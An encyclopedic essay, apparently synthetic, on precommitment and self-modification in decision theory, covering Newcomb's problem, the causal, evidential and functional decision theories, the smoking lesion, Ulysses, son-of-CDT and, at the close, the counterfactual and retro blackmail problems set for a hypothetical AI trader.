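# Precommitment and self-modification in decision theory: should rational agents bind their future selves?

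## Predictors, decision theories and what it means to bind oneself

Decision theory is the branch of philosophy and economics that studies which choices are rational for an agent, given her beliefs and desires. Much of it concerns one choice at one moment. An agent binds herself, or precommits, when she does something now that irrevocably fixes what she will do later, such as signing a contract she cannot escape. Self-modification is a more thorough kind of binding, in which she replaces her decision rule, for one problem or for all later ones. People mostly bind themselves because they distrust their willpower or expect their wishes to change. But some theories of rational choice imply that even an agent with perfect willpower and constant desires should sometimes pay to prevent herself from making a choice that, by the same theory, will be rational when the time comes.

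The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version given in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor whose forecasts have been right 99% of the time put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if the predictor expected her to take only that box. The predictor has already left when she chooses.

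| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* illustrates this with a friend who may look inside the opaque box but may not tell the agent what she sees. Whatever she finds, she will want the agent to take both boxes. The opposing argument is that nearly all one-boxers go home with $1,000,000, while nearly all two-boxers go home with $1,000.

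Suppose a convinced two-boxer hears about the game the day before the predictor makes the forecast, and somebody offers to bind her to take only the opaque box. She should accept, because being bound will lead the predictor to expect one-boxing. On these figures, the offer is worth up to $979,000 to her. If the same offer comes after the predictor has left, she should turn it down even if it is free.

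### One formula and three ways to read it

An act's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, where a utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. In an example from *Newcombology*, a walker values a dry walk at 10 without an umbrella and 8 with one, and a rainy walk at −5 without an umbrella and 2 with one. If the chance of rain is 20%, she should leave the umbrella at home, because that has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, while taking it has 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8.

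The umbrella has no bearing on the weather, which makes the case easy. Often the act does bear on the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* starts from a student who argues that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and also wasted effort if he is going to fail, so he had better not study. He has forgotten that studying makes passing more likely. The formula therefore needs the probability of each outcome *if* the agent performs the act:

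EU(act) = the sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome if act) × U(outcome)

These theories accept this formula but disagree about how to interpret the "if" in it. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, replaces the "if" with a placeholder and gets causal or evidential decision theory depending on what he fills it with. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third option. They all treat a dollar as one unit of utility in their calculations for Newcomb's problem.

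**Causal decision theory (CDT)** uses the probability of the outcome under an intervention on the act, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as P(outcome | do(act)). The agent imagines setting her act one way or the other, lets everything the act causes change with it, and holds everything else fixed. In Newcomb's problem, she therefore holds the contents of the opaque box fixed. If p is her probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so she takes both boxes whatever the value of p.

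**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** uses the ordinary conditional probability, P(outcome | act). The agent asks how good the news would be if she learned that she had performed the act. If she one-boxes, the box is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. If she two-boxes, the chance of a full box is 1%, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. She therefore takes one box. With these payoffs, EDT favors one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

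**Functional decision theory (FDT)** evaluates each option by how probable the outcomes would be if the agent's decision function returned that option. A decision function is the procedure that turns her beliefs and aims into a choice. A competent predictor has a model of that procedure, so when the agent imagines it returning "one-box", she imagines the predictor's forecast changing along with her own behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. The forecast and the behaviour match because the predictor and the agent compute, or model, the same function, much as two working calculators give the same answer to a sum without either affecting the other. The values are again 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing, so the functional decision theorist takes one box.

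EDT and FDT yield the same numbers here, but they differ in the smoking lesion problem, due to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In this problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. Smoking itself does not cause cancer, and people without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at 1,000 and avoiding the cancer at 1,000,000.

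A causal decision theorist smokes, since she gains 1,000 either way and cannot affect the lesion. A functional decision theorist also smokes, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning and she therefore has no reason to suppose it would be absent if she decided differently. On the usual account, an evidential decision theorist refrains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. That evidence outweighs the pleasure if it raises her probability of cancer by even a tenth of a percentage point.

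Many defenders of EDT reject that account of their view. According to their "tickle defence", as *Newcombology* explains, the lesion works through an urge to smoke, and the agent can notice the urge before she decides. Once she has taken it into account, the act itself tells her nothing more about the lesion, and she may as well smoke. The defence has a price, though. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that versions of EDT which smoke for this kind of reason also two-box in Newcomb's problem. The plain version of EDT gives these results:

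| Theory | What changes when the agent imagines a different act | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | The act and its effects | Both boxes | Smoke |
| EDT | Everything for which the act is evidence | One box | Refrain |
| FDT | The output of her decision function and whatever depends on it | One box | Smoke |

Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem look alike because in each, something outside the agent's causal control determines whether she gets the million, and she then decides whether to take a sure thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares use binding to argue that the problems differ. A causal decision theorist would accept a device that commits her to one-boxing before the predictor makes the forecast, but would reject one that commits her to giving up cigarettes before the cancer spreads, because only the first improves her chance of the million.

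This is good evidence that a predictor and a lesion differ in a way that matters to choice, but it is weaker evidence for one-boxing. A causal decision theorist can answer that the first device works by ordinary causation, because the commitment comes before the forecast and influences it. On this view, an unbound agent facing boxes that are already filled can no longer influence the forecast.

### Acts, policies and two senses of binding

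An act is what an agent does at a single point of choice. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make. A walker who will hear a weather forecast before she sets out has two acts, taking the umbrella or leaving it, but four policies: always take it, never take it, take it only if rain is forecast, or take it only if sun is forecast. Meacham uses a very general kind of policy, called a *comprehensive strategy*, that assigns an act to every decision problem.

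In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, the agent learns nothing relevant between the forecast and the choice, so it hardly matters whether we evaluate her act or her policy. The distinction becomes important when the predictor forecasts what the agent *would* do on seeing each possible observation. Her payoff may then depend on how she would have responded to something she never sees, which a description of her actual act leaves out. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer to formulate FDT as a choice among policies, although the problems in their paper come out the same either way.

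Meacham distinguishes two senses of binding. In the first, the agent has extra acts available. If her future is drawn as a tree, with choices at the forks and outcomes at the tips, then at each fork she has an additional act for every comprehensive strategy, which takes her straight to the outcome that strategy would have led to. Meacham also allows for partial binding, which removes some later branches and leaves her free to choose among the rest. In the second sense, the agent has the same acts available but more resolve, so she can settle on a plan and carry it out without fail.

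Resolve does not help someone who always does what her decision theory requires. If her plan agrees with the theory at every choice, she would have reached the same outcome without any strength of will. If the plan departs from the theory somewhere, she can carry it out only by ceasing to follow the theory. Meacham uses this argument to interpret Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who wrote in 2004 that rational agents do better in certain situations if they can bind themselves. The claim is true if binding oneself means having extra acts available and false if it means having extra resolve, so he takes them to mean the former. He concedes that the distinction is debatable, since one might describe an iron will as another option that leads directly to the planned outcome.

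Self-modification is one of the extra acts. An agent chooses to rewrite her decision rule while the old rule is still in force, and she judges the change by the old rule's standards. A causal decision theorist will therefore rewrite herself only where she expects doing so to have good effects. If she changes her rule for Newcomb's problem alone, the result resembles Meacham's partial binding; if she changes it for everything to come, she has in effect picked a comprehensive strategy. Self-modification differs from a contract or a locked door in the agent's attitude to the later choice. Someone kept from the second box by a locked door may still want to take it, whereas someone who has rewritten herself takes one box because she now judges that best.

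A penalty is a milder way to bind oneself, and it leaves the agent's decision theory unchanged. Suppose that before the prediction she signs an enforceable contract to forfeit $2,000 if she takes the transparent box. Two-boxing is then worth $1,000 less than one-boxing, whatever the opaque box contains. She therefore one-boxes while still following causal decision theory, and a predictor who knows about the contract will expect her to.

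### Ulysses and the two-boxer

The most famous case of binding involves no predictor. Ulysses, sailing home to Ithaca, must pass the island of the Sirens, whose song makes sailors want to stay there forever. He has his crew tie him to the mast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* represents his situation as a decision tree with two choices. He first chooses whether to be tied up or sail unbound. If he sails unbound, he chooses again once he can hear the song, this time between staying on the island and continuing home. Before he hears the song, he would most like to hear it and sail home unbound, then to get home with the humiliation of being tied up, and least of all to stay on the island.

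Theorists of sequential choice describe three ways of dealing with such a tree. A *naive* chooser picks the plan she currently likes best and assumes that she will follow it. A *sophisticated* chooser works out what she will want at each later fork and picks the best plan that she would actually carry out. A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and sticks to it, even at forks where she would choose otherwise if she were starting afresh. A sophisticated Ulysses asks to be tied to the mast because he foresees that he would otherwise steer towards the Sirens and never get home, which a naive Ulysses fails to foresee.

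Resolute choice is the controversial member of the group. The *Decision Theory* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that choosing against all one's present preferences for the sake of an old plan makes little sense, given what a preference is. If an agent cares about keeping to her plans, that concern should already figure in how she values the outcomes. This is close to Meacham's point about resolve. The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen defend resolute choice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) summarises their position, a rational agent acts on the way of deliberating that best serves her concerns, and that way includes some resoluteness.

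*Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment that classified subjects by how they handled inconsistency between their earlier and later preferences. Most were naive or resolute, with slightly more of them naive, and very few were sophisticated. This does not show which subjects were rational, but it suggests that one should not take for granted the foresight on which the case for binding relies.

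In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz traced the demand for commitment devices to the way people discount delayed rewards, and Jon Elster later made Ulysses the standard example of binding oneself. Suppose someone values a reward at its amount divided by one plus the number of days she must wait. She can have $100 in ten days or $150 in twelve. Today the smaller reward is worth 100/11, about 9.1, and the larger 150/13, about 11.5, so she plans to wait for the larger. On the tenth day the $100 is available immediately and is worth 100, while the $150 is two days away and is worth 50. Her preference has reversed, though she has learned nothing new about either reward. If she had discounted by the same proportion for each day of delay, her preference would not have changed.

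People who foresee such reversals can take precautions. *Dynamic Choice* describes a worker who always means to save for retirement but always prefers one more small indulgence when payday comes. She signs up for a program that automatically moves part of her pay into a retirement fund. She can leave only with a month's notice, and she pays a significant penalty for withdrawing money. People who expect their will to fail need similar precautions. Meacham describes an alcoholic who likes the company at the local bar and would do best to go there and not drink. Because he expects to give in, he should stay at home.

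In all these cases the agent expects some later self to have different desires, or to fail to act on the desires she has. Meacham sets such cases aside when he asks whether a decision rule is *self-recommending*, meaning that it ranks following itself among the best ways to decide. He considers only agents who expect to revise their beliefs properly in the light of evidence, whose utilities stay constant, and who are practically certain they will follow their rule. If someone doesn't want her later self to apply a rule because she expects to be drunk, forgetful or converted to new values, that is no criticism of the rule. Even under these restrictions, Meacham finds problems in which followers of CDT, and followers of EDT, would do better by their own standards with another rule.

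The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz draws the boundary in much the same place. He considers ideally rational agents whose basic desires are stable and who learn nothing relevant about the world between one choice and the next. One would expect such an agent to be able to rationally carry out any plan she could rationally choose, but he argues that under some forms of CDT she cannot. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, instead treats the kind of impatience that reverses an agent's preference between rewards as an instance of the same general problem, "dynamic inconsistency". The shared name fits the behaviour, since in both cases the agent plans one thing and then prefers another, but it obscures a difference in the cause.

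The two-boxer of the opening example wants money just as much when she stands in front of the boxes as she did on the day before the forecast, and she has no weakness of will to guard against. If she is naive, she plans to take one box and declines the binding as unnecessary, then changes her mind at the boxes and most likely finds the opaque one empty. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she will take both and pays for the binding. Ulysses can justify his ropes by pointing out that the song will change what he wants. She has to justify her binding while granting that her later self will share her aims and, by the theory she accepts, will reason correctly. The only thing that changes between the two days is what she can still bring about, since her choices can influence the forecast only before it is made.

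## Why causal decision theorists bind themselves before a prediction

Suppose an agent learns on Monday that she will face Newcomb's problem. On Tuesday the predictor studies her, predicts her choice, and either fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. On Wednesday she chooses. A causal decision theorist values an act by what it causes, so she needs to know what her acts on each day can still change.

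If she binds herself on Monday to take only the opaque box, the predictor will find on Tuesday that she is going to take only that box and will put the $1,000,000 in it. Each step causes the next in the ordinary way. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a post on LessWrong, describes someone who precommits before the examination as "directly causing box B [the opaque box] to be filled". By Wednesday, nothing she does can affect what is in the box. Binding herself then would only cost her the $1,000 in the transparent box, so she should pay up to $1,000 to avoid it.

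Planning to take one box is not enough, since an agent who always follows CDT will abandon the plan on Wednesday. She needs to do something on Monday that settles Wednesday's choice. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines that humans surrounded by chocolate-chip cookies have evolved the ability to make resolutions that they always carry out and cannot reconsider. Such a resolution would lock in the choice to take one box. He claims that all decision theories recommend making it, even though a causal agent will later wish she could have the second box. Schwarz also calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit herself before the prediction should do so.

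A causal decision theorist must bind herself while her actions can still affect the prediction, and that deadline may come well before the predictor fills the box. If the prediction rests on a brain scan on Tuesday morning, a contract she signs at noon is too late, even if the predictor doesn't fill the box until the evening. If the predictor finished gathering information before she heard of the game, she never had a chance to bind herself in time. A contract that the predictor never discovers is worse than none, because the predictor, expecting her to take both boxes, will leave the opaque one empty, and the contract will then oblige her to take only that box.

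### What binding is worth

Let r be the predictor's accuracy, and assume it is the same for agents who have bound themselves and agents who have not. If the agent binds herself, she will take one box, and the predictor will foresee this with probability r. Her expected payoff is r × $1,000,000. If she does not bind herself, she knows that she will take both boxes. She gets $1,000 for certain, and the opaque box is full only if the predictor makes a mistake, which has probability 1 − r. Subtracting the second payoff from the first gives the value of binding:

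r × $1,000,000 − [(1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000] = (2r − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

Binding raises her chance of getting the million from 1 − r to r, an increase of 2r − 1, but she gives up the $1,000.

| Predictor's accuracy (r) | Value of binding before the forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −$1,000 |
| 0.5005 | $0 |
| 0.51 | $19,000 |
| 0.75 | $499,000 |
| 0.99 | $979,000 |
| 1 | $999,000 |

The causal decision theorist breaks even on binding herself when 2r − 1 = 0.001, that is, when r = 0.5005. The essay *Against Newcomb* (2025) quotes the same threshold from the philosopher Bermúdez as the accuracy that the standard debate about Newcomb's problem requires. An evidential decision theorist also takes one box above this threshold, because she compares the same two sums. She compares them on Wednesday, with r as the strength of the evidence her act gives about the box, while the causal decision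 theorist compares them on Monday, with r as the chance that her binding will lead the predictor to fill the box.

The accuracy the predictor needs for binding to be worthwhile depends on the prizes. If the opaque box may hold M, the transparent box holds K, and the predictor is right with probability r, binding is worth (2r − 1)M − K and breaks even at r = 1/2 + K/2M. Johnson's (2025) slides for a talk, *Newcomb's Paradox*, use prizes of €10,000 and €1,000. With these prizes, binding is worth €8,800 at 99% accuracy and breaks even at 55%.

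Equal accuracy is a substantial assumption, since a predictor may be more accurate about people who have signed a contract than about people who are still undecided. More generally, binding is worth M times the difference it makes to the chance of a full box, minus K. Suppose the predictor fills the box for 99% of the people who bind themselves but is too trusting and also fills it for 90% of those who don't. Binding is then worth 0.09 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $89,000. An agent who could reliably fool the predictor would gain nothing by binding.

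Nothing in this reasoning requires a predictor with uncanny powers. Yudkowsky takes from McClennen a game in which a player called Row moves first and a player called Column moves second. These are their payoffs, with Row's first:

| | Column plays No-U | Column plays U |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays No-D | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays D | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column gains a point by playing U, whatever Row has done. Row can foresee this just by looking at Column's payoffs and assuming that Column wants more rather than less, so Row plays D and each of them gets 2. If Column first binds himself to No-U and Row knows it, Row will play No-D instead and Column will get 3. So Column should bind himself before Row moves, even though being bound leaves him a point worse off once Row has moved.

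### The copied prisoner's dilemma

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give a version in which the agent's opponent is an exact copy of her. They are concerned with the design of artificial agents, which someone could copy and which might be able to rewrite themselves. The two copies play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player chooses, without communicating, to cooperate or to defect. The payoffs to one player are:

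| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Both copies are deterministic and know they are identical, so they will make the same move. But because neither copy's move causes the other's, a causal decision theorist treats the probability p that the other cooperates as fixed. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so she defects whatever p is. Her copy reasons the same way, and each gets 1 when both could have had 2.

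Soares and Fallenstein add two opportunities for self-modification:

1. At t=1, the agent may rewrite her decision rule.
2. At t=2, somebody copies her.
3. At t=3, each copy may rewrite its own decision rule.
4. At t=4, the copies play.

At t=1 there is only one agent, and both players will inherit any change she makes. If she installs a rule of cooperating with her copy, both will cooperate and her expected payoff is 2. If she leaves CDT in place, both will defect and her expected payoff is 1. Under CDT, she should therefore install the cooperative rule.

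Suppose she misses that chance. At t=3, each copy again considers installing cooperation, but the change would now affect only the copy that makes it. By the calculation above, it would lower that copy's payoff from 2p + 1 to 2p, whereas the same change before the copying would have raised her payoff by one point. Following CDT, both copies decline the change and defect.

According to Soares and Fallenstein, this happens even though the agent's preferences have not changed. To find the best act, she needs both a set of preferences and a way of working out what would happen if she acted differently. They call the combination an *optimization target*. CDT works out what would happen by changing the agent's present act and following its effects. At t=1, those effects include both players' moves, but at t=3 they include only one player's, so the target changes. The agent at t=1 can foresee that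 her successors will pursue a different target, and CDT recommends paying for a chance to precommit in order to prevent this.

The diagnosis fits Newcomb's problem exactly, since one woman wants the same money on Monday and on Wednesday. It fits the example with copies less clearly. After t=2, each copy wants a high score for itself, which may not be the preference that the single agent had at t=1, when she had no rival. If the copies cared about their combined score, they would not need binding. Cooperating would then be worth 4 if the other cooperated and 3 if it defected, while defecting would be worth 3 and 2, so a causal decision theorist would cooperate at t=3 without having bound herself. The example therefore depends on the copies being selfish towards each other. Newcomb's problem shows more clearly that the causal standpoint can change while preferences stay the same.

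Soares and Fallenstein concede that CDT recommends the right action for an outsider. If a programmer can alter one copy after the copying without affecting the other, she should make that copy defect, as CDT implies. At t=3, though, both copies have the same opportunity and the same reasons, so any change in one will also occur in the other. A causal decision theorist treats her own choice at t=3 as if it were the programmer's edit. Her critics call this a mistake because she is considering an outcome she knows cannot happen, in which one copy cooperates while the other defects. She can reply that she doesn't expect that outcome and uses it only to work out what her own move contributes.

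The copy need not be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who will make the same move as you 90% of the time. If binding at t=1 gave the agent such an opponent, she could expect 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from committing to cooperate and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 from remaining a defector. She would still gain 0.6 by binding, and she would gain something as long as the probability of matching moves was above 75%.

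### Two offers of commitment

Nozick, who favored taking both boxes, asked one-boxers how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like the smoking lesion. In those cases, most people think an agent should do what is better either way, even though doing it is a bad sign. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers set aside the fact that taking both boxes pays more whatever the opaque box contains. Many two-boxers see no difference between the cases. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who gave an early defense of causal decision theory, wrote in 1978 that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as their own version of such a case.

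Yudkowsky (2010) tries to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion problem by asking what a causal agent would commit to in advance. He replaces smoking with chewing gum because he feared that the real link between smoking and cancer would influence people's answers. In his example, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before age 50, compared with 10% of those who don't. A gene makes people both fond of gum and prone to abscesses, while gum itself protects against them. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Committing never to chew gum would therefore raise an agent's risk of death by ten percentage points if she has the gene and by three if she doesn't. A causal decision theorist has no reason to make that commitment, but she has good reason to commit to taking one box before the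 predictor examines her.

Yudkowsky and Soares later restated the test with the smoking lesion, using two devices. One commits a causal decision theorist to one-boxing, and the other commits her to giving up cigarettes before the cancer spreads. She "would leap at the first opportunity, and scorn the second". An earlier deadline would not improve the second offer, because even giving up smoking before the lesion formed would not prevent it. The lesion does not depend on what she is going to do. The table shows what each commitment is worth to her, and its first row assumes a 99% accurate predictor.

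| Commitment | Made early | Made late |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | +$979,000 (before the forecast) | −$1,000 (after it) |
| Cooperate with a copy | +1 point (before the copying) | −1 point (after it) |
| Refuse to smoke | −$1,000 (before the lesion forms) | −$1,000 (after it) |

This answers Nozick's request for a difference between the two problems, although it may not be the difference that one-boxers need. In both problems, something earlier causes both the agent's choice and the outcome she cares about. The lesion causes the smoking and the cancer. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's state of mind on Tuesday leads to both the forecast and her choice on Wednesday. She can alter that state of mind on Monday, whereas no resolution will remove a lesion or keep one from forming.

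A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still take both boxes, because by Wednesday she cannot affect her earlier state of mind, just as she cannot affect whether she has a lesion. Her theory does distinguish predictors from lesions, since both of the test's verdicts come from applying it. Even if she thinks the predictor rewards irrationality, she can still bind herself on Monday, because it is rational at that point to arrange to get the reward.

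Yudkowsky calls the test a preliminary argument, which seems right. An argument from the test to one-boxing also needs the premise that the relation between choice and forecast still matters on Wednesday, when it is no longer causal. Functional decision theorists support this premise by appealing to subjunctive dependence, but causal decision theorists deny that such dependence gives them a reason to act. The two offers do not settle that disagreement, because both sides predict the same response to each offer.

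### Burgess's two stages

Some of the appeal of one-boxing may come from thinking about what to commit to before the prediction is made. Schwarz describes an undergraduate class in which few of the one-boxers were evidential decision theorists. Many of them came to agree that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent, although evidential decision theory recommends taking both in that case. They argued that committing to one box makes it likely that the million will be there. Schwarz finds this argument most convincing when the agent knows before the prediction that she will face the problem.

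In 2004, the philosopher Simon Burgess proposed a solution based on the distinction between the days. He divides Newcomb's problem into two stages. The first lasts until the predictor has all the information it will use for the forecast, and the second is everything after that. Burgess, as quoted by Johnson, advises committing to one box in the first stage and adds that "if you are in the second stage you should two-box". The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's paradox* explains why he gives the first stage more weight. A player in the first stage can influence whether she gets the million, but in the second she can settle only whether she gets the thousand. Burgess also points out that we are all in the first stage now.

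If he is right about that, his advice applies even to people who never expect to meet a predictor. Someone who thinks she has a probability q of one day playing the game against a 99% accurate predictor should value a standing commitment to one-box at q × $979,000. If q is one in a million, the commitment is worth about 98 cents to her, which may outweigh the effort of making a resolution.

Burgess sees no conflict in telling someone to commit to an act and also saying that the act would be a mistake, because making the commitment influences the forecast and taking the box does not. One can therefore have a reason to intend something without having a reason to do it. He compares this to the puzzle in Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), in which a billionaire will pay you a million tomorrow morning if tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a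 day. You have an excellent reason to form the intention, but by the afternoon you will already have the money or have missed it, so drinking will gain you nothing.

Burgess also offers an explanation of why one-boxing looks attractive in the second stage. The expected payoffs usually cited, $990,000 for one-boxers and $11,000 for two-boxers, each rest on evidence that the agent would have only if she took that option, a point he examines again in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (2012). While she is deliberating, she has one body of evidence, which gives her one probability that the box is full. Whatever that probability is, two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher. Burgess's argument clarifies the causal position more than it refutes the evidential one, since evidential decision theorists think an agent *should* judge each act by the evidence that performing it would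 provide.

Burgess does not extend this analysis to every related problem. David Lewis held that a prisoner's dilemma between two people who reason alike is a Newcomb problem, but Burgess disagrees because the causal structures differ. His objection is weaker when the players are copies of a single agent. That agent, at t=1, is a common cause of both players' moves, just as the player's state of mind in Newcomb's problem is a common cause of the prediction and the choice. The two-stage advice would be to commit to cooperating before being copied, and to defect if one has failed to do so.

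A harder question for Burgess is what kind of commitment he has in mind. A contract or a locked door would work, because it would leave the player no decision to make in the second stage. But Burgess recommends an "unqualified resolution", made with no intention of wavering, and *Newcomb's paradox* reports that he insists he is not telling her to change her mind later. Kavka rules out hypnotists and outside incentives to see whether someone can form an intention without them. It is hard to intend to drink the toxin if you can see that you will have no reason to drink it. A player who accepts Burgess's advice for the second stage is in much the same position. If she can still take both boxes after making her resolution, causal reasoning favours taking them, and a good predictor will have noticed that she reasons causally. Her resolution will earn her the million only if it removes the option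 of taking both boxes, or if she will keep to it even though her own theory favours taking both.

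## What a causal agent would rewrite itself into

A causal decision theorist who sees Newcomb's problem coming wants to be a one-boxer by the time the predictor studies her. She could bind herself for that game alone. But suppose she can replace her whole decision rule with any other she can write down. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, if she follows CDT, she will then stop using it in future dilemmas but keep using it in Newcomb-like problems already under way. The rule she would install is called *son-of-CDT*. It differs from both EDT and FDT because she chooses it by CDT's standards.

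### Two scanners

Suppose a causal agent can rewrite herself at noon. One predictor, the morning scanner, examined her at nine, and another, the afternoon scanner, will examine her at three. Tomorrow she will play a separate game of Newcomb's problem against each. Both predictors are 99% accurate, and the morning scanner's prediction took into account that she could rewrite herself at noon.

At noon she chooses which rule to install, and she judges each rule by what installing it would cause. Her choice affects the afternoon scanner's forecast, so the afternoon game is worth the usual $990,000 to her if her new rule is to take one box and $11,000 if it is to take both. Nothing she does at noon affects the morning scanner's forecast, so her probability p that the morning scanner filled the box is the same whichever rule she installs.

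| Rule she installs at noon | Expected total from both games |
|---|---|
| One box from each scanner | $990,000 + $1,000,000p |
| One box from the afternoon scanner, both from the morning scanner | $991,000 + $1,000,000p |
| Both boxes from the afternoon scanner, one from the morning scanner | $11,000 + $1,000,000p |
| Both boxes from each scanner | $12,000 + $1,000,000p |

Whatever p is, she should install the rule of taking one box from the afternoon scanner and both from the morning scanner. The morning scanner has probably predicted this, so p is only 0.01 and she can expect $1,001,000 from the two games. Someone who reliably took one box from each scanner could expect $1,980,000. She can work this out at noon without changing her mind, because taking both boxes from the morning scanner still adds $1,000 when p is 0.01.

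Soares and Fallenstein state the general result that, at time t, CDT recommends that an agent rewrite herself to always perform whichever later act would have been causally best from the standpoint of t. The rewritten agent takes account of every forecast that the rewriting could influence and treats all other forecasts as fixed. She does well in all Newcomb-like problems that begin after t and badly in those that began before it.

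Arbital's *Son of CDT*, a wiki entry, describes the same pair of predictors and adds a point about later generations. If the new agent builds further agents, they will all care about whether a predictor's knowledge is causally downstream of the same original moment, because a son-of-CDT agent keeps judging from noon. Suppose a third predictor scans the agent on Saturday and she gets another chance to rewrite herself on Sunday. A plain causal decision theorist would ignore Saturday's forecast because she can no longer influence it. The son-of-CDT agent still counts it, because it came after noon and depended on the rule she installed then. She therefore has no motive to change her rule again, so it is stable, unlike CDT.

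As with simpler kinds of binding, the agent's choice depends on whether her rewriting could influence the forecast, regardless of when the predictor makes it. The son-of-CDT agent will therefore treat two predictors differently if one examined her new code and the other deduced it from the old code, even when both reach the same correct forecast. This is hard to defend as a way of choosing, since both forecasts tell her equally well what is in the box, and it makes sense only as the result of a calculation that the original causal agent carried out at noon.

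### How firm the derivation is

Soares and Fallenstein argue for their description of the rule but don't prove it formally. A formal model in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) supports one step. In it, an agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that will fine her $2,000 for two-boxing. A causal agent signs only if she can do so before the prediction. Against a 99% accurate predictor, the contract would leave her $679,000 better off on average, after subtracting its price.

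The same paper proves that a causal agent calculates the same values whether she evaluates her next act alone or her whole future policy. So she can't win the million just by thinking in terms of policies. In her calculation, an earlier forecast is unaffected whether she sets one later act or all of them at once.

Forum writers disagree about whether she would choose the mixed rule. Some argue that she should build a successor who follows FDT or something like it, because she wants the successor who will earn the most and this one would earn more in Newcomb-like problems. Others reply that this successor would get more from the morning scanner only if building it changed the scanner's forecast. One proponent of the FDT successor conceded that they had assumed the predictor would revise the forecast on learning of the new agent.

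That concession settles the case of the two scanners but leaves a gap in the general claim. If she were certain she would never meet a predictor that used old information, the mixed rule and a purely functional one would have the same value for her, and she might install whichever was easier to write. The mixed rule's only advantage is that it never gives up a thousand dollars because of a forecast she believes she cannot influence.

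The derivation also assumes that other people respond only to what she chooses or would choose, not to the reasoning behind her choices. If she expected somebody to give fortunes to agents simply for having the rule "always pick the alphabetically first option", CDT would recommend becoming such an agent. The decision rule she would install therefore depends on the problems she expects to face.

### A blackmailer with the original source code

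Soares and Fallenstein use two blackmail problems to show what they think is a serious weakness in the mixed rule. In both, the agent is an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market. In the version they call Counterfactual Blackmail, a researcher known for honesty obtains the agent's source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending the researcher $100 million before then. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only when quite sure that the agent will pay.

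If the virus is out, a causal agent compares losing $100 million with losing $150 million and pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that would refuse never receives the demand. If a causal agent realizes this early enough and can rewrite itself before the researcher gets the code, it will install a rule of refusing, which saves it $100 million if the researcher was certain to come. Son-of-CDT therefore handles this problem well.

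Retro Blackmail changes the order of events. The researcher first obtains the agent's original source code. The agent can then install a patch that will make it refuse all such demands. The researcher decides whether to release the virus only after the agent has had this chance. The researcher knows about the patch and, when predicting what the agent will do, works out whether an agent with the original code would install it.

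Installing the patch would not make the researcher less likely to release the virus, because the researcher's decision depends on what the original code would do, and nothing the agent does now can change that code. Let q be the agent's probability that the researcher will predict that it declines the patch and pays, which is also its probability that the researcher will release the virus. An unpatched agent expects to lose 100q million dollars and a patched one 150q million, so the patch has an expected cost of 50q million dollars.

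| Probability that the predicted agent declines the patch (q) | Expected loss without the patch | Expected loss with the patch | Most the agent would pay to avoid the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $150 million | $50 million |
| 0.5 | $50 million | $75 million | $25 million |
| 0.1 | $10 million | $15 million | $5 million |
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

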